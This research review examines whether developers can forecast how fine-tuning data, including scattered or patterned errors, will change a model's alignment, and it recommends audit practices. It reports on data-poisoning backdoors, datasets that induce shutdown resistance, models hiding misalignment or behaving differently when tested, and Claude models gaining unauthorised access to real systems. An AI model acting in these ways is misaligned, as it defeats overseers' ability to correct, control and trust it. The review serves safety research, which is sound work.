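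Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. On average, the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. An earlier study they cite, which used larger models, found documents supporting a given fact among the 500 highest-scoring pretraining documents in only 30–55% of cases.

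The scores also depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) found that three popular methods gave inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changed. In one case, an example had a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how data affects the whole spread of results over repeated training runs. They found training examples that drastically change this spread without necessarily changing the average. Noise may have the same effect, as when flipped review labels made Llama-2's accuracy very unpredictable.

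### Random deletions

Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of a forecast f̂ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

The error in predicting the result of a training run has two parts. The first is the error in predicting the average result over many seeds, which a better method can reduce. The second is run-to-run variance, which no forecast based on the data alone can remove. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminated this variance by fixing the seed, the data order and every other source of randomness. They also replaced the classic approximation with an exact calculation of the derivative, working backwards through every training step.

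Ilyas and Engstrom then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, on instruction data. They repeatedly deleted a different random 1% of the examples, retrained the model, and compared the predicted and actual losses on knowledge questions. The rank correlation was 0.97, whereas older methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, it was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods. The predictions were less accurate when they deleted up to 20% of the data, as we would expect from a straight-line approximation.

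This is the closest that research has come to forecasting the effect of random changes at the company's noise rate, but deleting an answer is different from corrupting it. In principle, the method could represent a correction by lowering the wrong answer's weight from 1 to 0 and raising the right answer's weight from 0 to 1, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested only deletions. They also predicted losses, not refusals or honesty. Each forecast applies to one seed, so the company would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds to predict the average result of a training recipe.

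The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes need adjusting to meet this condition. Each predicted quantity also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The company could predict its average test loss with one such calculation, since an average is a single number, but predicting 1,000 individual answers would take 1,000 calculations. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by calculating influences for a few weighted combinations of test questions and using those to estimate the influences for individual questions. Their largest language model had 92 million parameters.

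### The model's internal response to a dataset

A cheaper approach uses the untrained model's reaction to the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed this procedure:

1. Run each training example through the model without updating its weights, and record the internal activity at the last token in every layer.
2. Average the recordings over the dataset to get one vector h for each layer.
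3. Add a multiple of h to the model's activity while it answers test questions, so that the activity a becomes a + αh.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question.

They tested it on datasets that pass on preferences by subliminal learning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected these preferences in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, as a percentage.

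| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the right direction in three of the four cases, but the predicted size was far off for Reagan. For another model, Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted that 23.2% of answers would name pandas, but the actual rate was 63.4%.

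The method simulates the content of the data but not the general effects of fine-tuning, which partly explains why it failed for New York City. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered that rate, from 75.8% to 0.8%, so the biased data raised it slightly compared with a clean control.

Even the good predictions look better than a real forecast would, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. A developer couldn't identify that result without already knowing the answer. The prediction depends heavily on α. With h taken from just four of the Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 15.6% at α = 1 but zero at α = 3, where the interference was strong enough to make the model write nonsense.

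The safety forecasts have a further problem. For one set of harmless instructions, adding 2h raised the predicted rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 47.3%, but subtracting 2h raised it to 48.0%. Part of the predicted effect may therefore come from disturbing the model and not from the content of the data. (For a second set, only adding h had a clear effect.)

The method takes an average, so whatever the examples don't share largely cancels in h, and the method would predict almost no effect from scattered errors. This prediction agrees with the theory but isn't evidence for it, because it follows from the averaging. A hundred consistent errors among 10,000 examples would make up only 1% of the average, and Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work.

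Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict the side effects of deliberate training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They measured side effects with 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If a model followed a value in 60% of that value's scenarios before training on another value and in 80% afterwards, the side effect counts as 0.5, because training closed half the gap to 100%.

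One study tried to predict how training a model on one value would affect its other values. For each value, it recorded the model's internal activity on answers that support the value and on answers that oppose it, and took the difference. If the differences for two values point in similar directions, training on one value should also strengthen the other. The study also compared gradients and changes in weights. The best methods that used internal activity reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05.

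No similarity score could have reached a correlation above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 can help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but it is too weak to rule any out.

### Asking a language model to forecast

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test of whether a language model can predict misalignment by reading the training data. Its more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one kind of failure.

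Ten of the datasets contain 1,000 flawed answers each, such as financial advice with overconfident predictions. Six contain correct answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of conversations, Dolci and UltraChat, and most of these 16 have flawed examples mixed in at rates of 10%, 25% or 50%.

To find the true outcomes, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, with 20 attempts per question. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than

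$$\tau = \hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$$

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the same model showed after fine-tuning on the six correct datasets. The multiplier K keeps false alarms on correct data to about 5% or less. This does the job of a clean control.

The final test had 426 questions about the five most capable models and about datasets that the forecasters had not learned from. The failure increased in about 22% of cases. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

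| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A model forecasting its own changes | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.653 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Three frontier models, told how weaker models changed | 0.72–0.76 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

The decomposed forecaster splits the task between several programs. One language model samples 100–200 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Another reads the report and scores the data. A simple statistical formula, logistic regression, then combines four signals:

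- **Base rate:** how often this kind of failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Coherence:** how strongly the flaws suggest a deliberate trait that a model could adopt, as opposed to random noise or incompetence.
- **Breadth:** the highest coherence score that the dataset receives for any of the failures. A dataset that pushes strongly towards one failure usually increases several.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the model chose the bad answers before fine-tuning.

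Breadth has the most weight in the formula. When every signal is at its average, the predicted chance that the failure increases is 12%. It rises to about 48% if coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, and falls to about 2% if both are one standard deviation below. The forecasts are reasonably well calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.173 for a constant forecast of 22%.

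The forecaster clearly predicts better when it reads the data. Without the coherence and breadth signals, AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.736 in a version fitted on slightly less data. But the forecaster mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is and has little information about how a particular model will react to it. In the outcomes used for training, about 40% of the variation came from how particular models reacted to particular datasets, combined with measurement noise. The dataset itself accounted for 33%.

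The coherence signal relies on the distinction between consistent and random errors, so its success fits the rest of the evidence. But the benchmark doesn't test that distinction directly, because none of its 32 datasets contains purely random errors. Researchers wrote all the flawed examples to show a particular failure. A low score for scattered mistakes is therefore a plausible but untested prediction. Also, the lowest rate of flawed examples was 10%, ten times the company's rate.

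### Using forecasts to clean data

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's safety filter. Their system deleted 244 conversations, and as a control they instead deleted 244 at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning then raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, in percentage points.

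| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering improved the score of all three models, but random deletion worked better for GPT-4.1. Deleting a random quarter of the data also doubled the increase in Qwen3.5-4B and nearly halved it in GPT-4.1. Chance differences between fine-tuning runs may therefore be about as large as the effect of the filter.

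Filtering had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. Another language model held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the average rating by 0.13 without filtering and by 0.09 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In audits of up to 10 turns, the rating rose by 0.26 without filtering and by 0.31 with it, so the filtered version looked slightly worse.

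The filter worked better when the data contained more for it to remove. After the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

### Searching for data with surprising effects

Forecasters need to practise on datasets whose effects are hard to predict, and until recently researchers had found only a few dozen. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for more. In one of their methods, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, and a program generates about 150 examples from each description and fine-tunes a small Qwen model on them. A description scores well if the data looks natural, the fine-tuned model acquires a chosen behaviour, and automatic readers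 fail to predict that behaviour. The language model then revises the highest-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats. Another method trains a generator by reinforcement learning, and two more adapt techniques from subliminal learning.

The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending drunk driving. One dataset consists of everyday questions with ordinary answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies.

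Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets cause more than one, so a random choice would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a frontier model was right 86% of the time.

About 67% of the datasets in this study made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have done about as well as the researchers. The frontier model also chose that answer often, which raised its score. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the frontier model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

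Three frontier models all failed to name the intended behaviour for 20% of the whole collection. This shows that natural-looking data with unexpected effects is easy to produce. The share of ordinary datasets with hidden effects may not be 20%, because the search favoured data that automatic readers misjudge.

Some of these effects may be due to chance in a single training run. Ye and colleagues checked each candidate with a stricter judge, but the judge scored answers from the same fine-tuned model, so this check couldn't rule out chance. They report that some effects disappeared when they trained again. The evidence from other models is more reassuring, because 72% of the datasets also caused the behaviour in all five other models they tried. The effects that are hardest to predict also seem to be the least dependable, since this share was 84% for datasets whose effect all three automatic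 readers predicted and 53% for datasets whose effect none of them predicted.

### Forecasts for the company's errors

If the 100 wrong answers all recommend overdoses, the company could reasonably use a language model to look for the pattern and rank the traits most at risk. It could also fine-tune a small model first, since results from weaker models improved the forecasts of all three frontier models that were given them. These methods often get the direction of a change right and rank datasets by risk better than chance, but they don't reliably predict how large the change will be. For individual answers, forecasts are accurate only for the loss on particular test questions, in training runs with every source of randomness fixed.

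The company has no tested method for predicting the effect of scattered mistakes. None of these studies forecast how purely random errors would change a model's behaviour and then checked the forecast. The formula for random targets closely matches the rise in GPT-2's loss, but it was compared with results that were already known, and loss doesn't measure honesty or refusals.

A test at a noise rate of 1% would also be uninformative on its own, because a forecaster who always predicts no change would probably be right almost every time. In a better test, forecasters would receive pairs of datasets, one with random errors and the other with the same number of consistent errors, and predict the average change and the spread between runs for each.

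## What limited prediction means for alignment

Developers can't yet forecast reliably how a dataset will change a model. This matters for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, because developers align models mostly by training them on chosen data. The resulting worry goes like this:

1. Developers align a model largely through its training data.
2. Small changes in that data can change the model's behaviour in ways that nobody foresaw.
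3. People and AI systems that read the data often miss the changes that matter.
4. So a developer can't infer from inspecting the data that the model is safe.

This doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous, only that data which looks clean is weak evidence of safety.

### How well the steps hold up

The claim that alignment comes through data is the easiest to defend. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) lists the main methods, including instruction tuning, training on human preferences and Anthropic's constitutional AI, and points out that each works by changing the data the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become part of that data, so nobody can inspect all of it before training begins. Developers also use safeguards such as monitoring, which limit the damage a misaligned model can do but don't make it aligned.

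Whether a small change to fine-tuning data has a large effect depends on the kind of change. Most of the evidence is against scattered errors having large effects. Their effects on the weights largely cancel out, and at a rate of 1% they should lower accuracy by less than most tests can detect. But the experiments with low noise rates measured loss or accuracy, so it is an extrapolation to claim that such errors don't affect honesty and refusals.

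For patterned data, the claim is right only about what can happen. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment from 300 wrong answers mixed with many correct ones.

The evidence that readers miss important patterns comes mainly from datasets that researchers built or selected to be misleading. A doctor would quickly notice 100 answers that recommend overdoses. Inspection can therefore give a developer good reason to reject a dataset, but finding nothing wrong is a much weaker reason to trust it.

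### Why good training results can mislead

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that a developer can't predict a model's behaviour from how well it fits its training data. Two networks can fit the same data equally well but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new prompts. Training may even favour a simpler solution that fits slightly worse.

They base this on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks generalise. Suppose that U is a simple, misaligned solution and V is a complex, aligned one. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of U is approximately

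$$\ln\frac{p(U)}{p(V)} \approx (\lambda_V - \lambda_U)\ln n \;-\; n\,(\ell_U - \ell_V)$$

where ℓ is a solution's average loss on the training data and λ measures its complexity. The first term rewards U for being simple, and the second penalises it for fitting the data worse. The penalty grows faster with n, so V wins eventually, but U can win while data is limited.

The formula shows why the placement of errors matters. Suppose the company has 10,000 examples and the two solutions give identical answers to all but 100 of them. On each of those 100, the correct answer makes V's loss 1 lower than U's. If U's complexity is lower by 5, U gains 5 × ln 10,000, or about 46 units, from its simplicity, and V gains 100 units from the data, which leaves V, the aligned solution, ahead by 54.

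If 100 wrong answers are added and scattered through the data, about one of them lands among the 100 decisive examples, and the rest count equally against both solutions. Even if that one error favours U, the misaligned solution, by a full unit, V still wins by 52. But if all 100 errors land on the decisive examples and favour U, U wins by 146. About 27 such errors would be enough to change which solution wins.

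The figures are invented, and the theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, whereas developers use gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some support for the theory from an experiment in which small transformers approached a simple solution first and a more complex one later, as it would suggest. But the calculation also leaves out everything a pretrained model has already learned. It shows how a few patterned errors could matter, but the company can't use it to estimate how likely this is.

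### Replies to the argument

Developers often don't know whether the errors in their data are random, so they can't safely assume that most are harmless noise. Errors from one supplier, labelling rule or automatic checker tend to share a pattern, and a reward model trained on random errors can turn them into consistent ones.

Another reply is that models with different weights can behave the same way. Chang and colleagues' results support this, because models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed failed to refuse nearly the same set of prompts. But the average refusal rate can stay the same while responses to particular prompts change. Suppose two versions of the assistant each refuse 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests. They may fail on the same 20 requests, or on 40 different requests between them. In the second case, the company could block every failure it found in the first version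 and still release the second with 20 unblocked failures and the same score.

The most persuasive reply is that developers don't have to predict a model's behaviour, because they can measure it after training. Cundy recommends thorough evaluation after any change to a deployed model, even one that seems unrelated to alignment. Measurement also catches problems whatever their cause, including ones nobody would suspect from reading the data.

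Testing can miss rare failures. If a model passes all N independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests.

Anthropic's search for rare incidents gives an idea of how much work it takes to find them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude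 to review, and the review found no further cases as serious. Nobody has linked these incidents to noisy training data, but they show that a search can miss an incident because it leaves out the transcripts that contain it.

Conditional behaviour is harder still, because more tests of the same kind don't help. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes behaved well until a user mentioned a fishing trip. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that most evaluations stay close to the training data, like testing a fork-recognition system on a new fork of a familiar design. Having a chatbot make decisions with much higher stakes is more like showing that system a wooden fork with two prongs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the AI evaluation organisation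 METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was.

### What researchers propose to rely on

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think alignment needs a science of how data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. They compare current practice to early steam engineering, which relied largely on tinkering. As pressures and temperatures rose, accidents made a theory of heat necessary for safety. The researchers expect advanced AI to push the world similarly far beyond familiar conditions.

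The comparison is a reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that researchers will develop one in time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable, but they point out that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large models and that other scientific problems once looked impossible. This justifies the research, but a developer deciding whether to release a model this month can't wait for its results.

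*Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests an approach developers can try sooner, which is to train models directly on the decisions they worry about, such as whether to help a user who argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. The essay acknowledges that little research has tested this for alignment, and warns that the training could backfire if developers use it to tell a capable model that it has one goal while the rest of its training rewards another.

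Anthropic comes closer to relying on an audit of the finished model. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company claims that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It considers such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" to have arisen from the training process, and "unlikely" given its tests of the models. The stronger overall claim also draws on experience with earlier models and with models deliberately trained to misbehave.

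Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that could hide its misalignment would undermine both the tests and the reassuring record of similar earlier models. Anthropic therefore argues separately that its models are unlikely to have a strong ability to hide misalignment. The limitations it lists for its case include models' awareness of being tested and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

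Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

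The review doesn't discuss errors in fine-tuning data. But if limited capability is the main reason for confidence, that confidence should fall as models improve, unless audits improve too.

Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasting could complement audits if it improves. An audit finds a problem only after the misaligned model exists. Repairing each failure with more safety training may fit the model to the tests that revealed the failure, or teach it to hide its misalignment. Forecasts could also help when AI systems run fine-tuning experiments without a person to check the results. Their forecaster ranks risky cases much better than chance, but they don't yet consider forecasts reliable enough to guide the choice of training data. They have tested the forecaster only on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples and on failures named in advance. They suggest adapting it to predict whether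 a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, which would be more useful for effects that nobody has anticipated.

For a company that wants to release a model now, tests of the finished model are the best evidence available. Forecasts can help decide what to test, and a theory might one day show which tests are unnecessary, but I don't think either can replace the tests yet.

### Consequences for data audits and safety tests

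A company can use a clean control, a set of models fine-tuned on a corrected version of the same data, to separate the effect of the errors from the weaker refusals that Fraser and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning. Correcting the data takes the most time. At five minutes per answer, checking 10,000 answers takes about 830 hours. The company could instead correct a random 2,000 in about 170 hours, then fine-tune one set of models on the original versions and another on the corrected ones. The experiment with 600 BIRD items worked this way. This method measures the effect of errors at their natural rate, but a smaller dataset may give a different result from the full one, and at an error rate of 1%, the 2,000 answers would contain only about 20 errors.

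Developers are more likely to catch misalignment if they repeat fine-tuning and safety tests with several seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein found three models that became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with another. If a dataset misaligns one run in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, five runs have a 33% chance, and ten have an 11% chance. The compute needed rises in proportion to the number of runs. Cundy's three seeds at each of 18 LoRA ranks required 54 fine-tuning runs of a model with 32 billion weights, and the results were still noisy. A developer who can't afford this for a large model can repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, but neither fully represents the real training process. Repeated runs show how the data tends to affect a model, but the developer still needs to test the particular model it releases.

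**The whole mixture needs auditing as well as its parts.** In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a set of number lists had no visible effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean lists, so testing the two sets separately would have found nothing. Checking datasets one by one also can't reveal a missing one, such as the dataset about harmful instructions that Anthropic accidentally left out of Claude Opus 4's training. The parts still need their own tests, because clean data in the mixture can keep standard questions from revealing misalignment.

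With 20 datasets, there are 190 pairs and about a million possible combinations, so nobody can test them all. A more realistic plan has 41 runs: one on the whole mixture, 20 on single datasets and 20 that each leave one dataset out. Repeating each run with five seeds would raise the total to 205. The plan can still miss a pattern that two datasets share, since leaving out either one may change nothing.

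**Patterned errors are worth looking for first.** In the experiments by Krestnikov and by Liu and Jin, consistent errors lowered accuracy more than equal numbers of random ones. Reading a random sample of examples is a poor way to find a pattern, because the sample may contain too few errors. The automatic auditor in Chen and colleagues' forecaster samples 100–200 examples. A random 200 of the company's 10,000 examples would contain two of the 100 wrong answers on average. It would have a 40% chance of containing at most one, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

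The company would do better to group the data by supplier, topic and format and sample from each group. If all 100 errors are among 150 questions about doses, ten examples from that group would contain about six or seven errors. Grouping is easy when the company has recorded where each example came from. Those records also help with patterns that no reader can see, such as subliminal learning from number lists, because the company can check whether a copy of its own starting model generated the lists.
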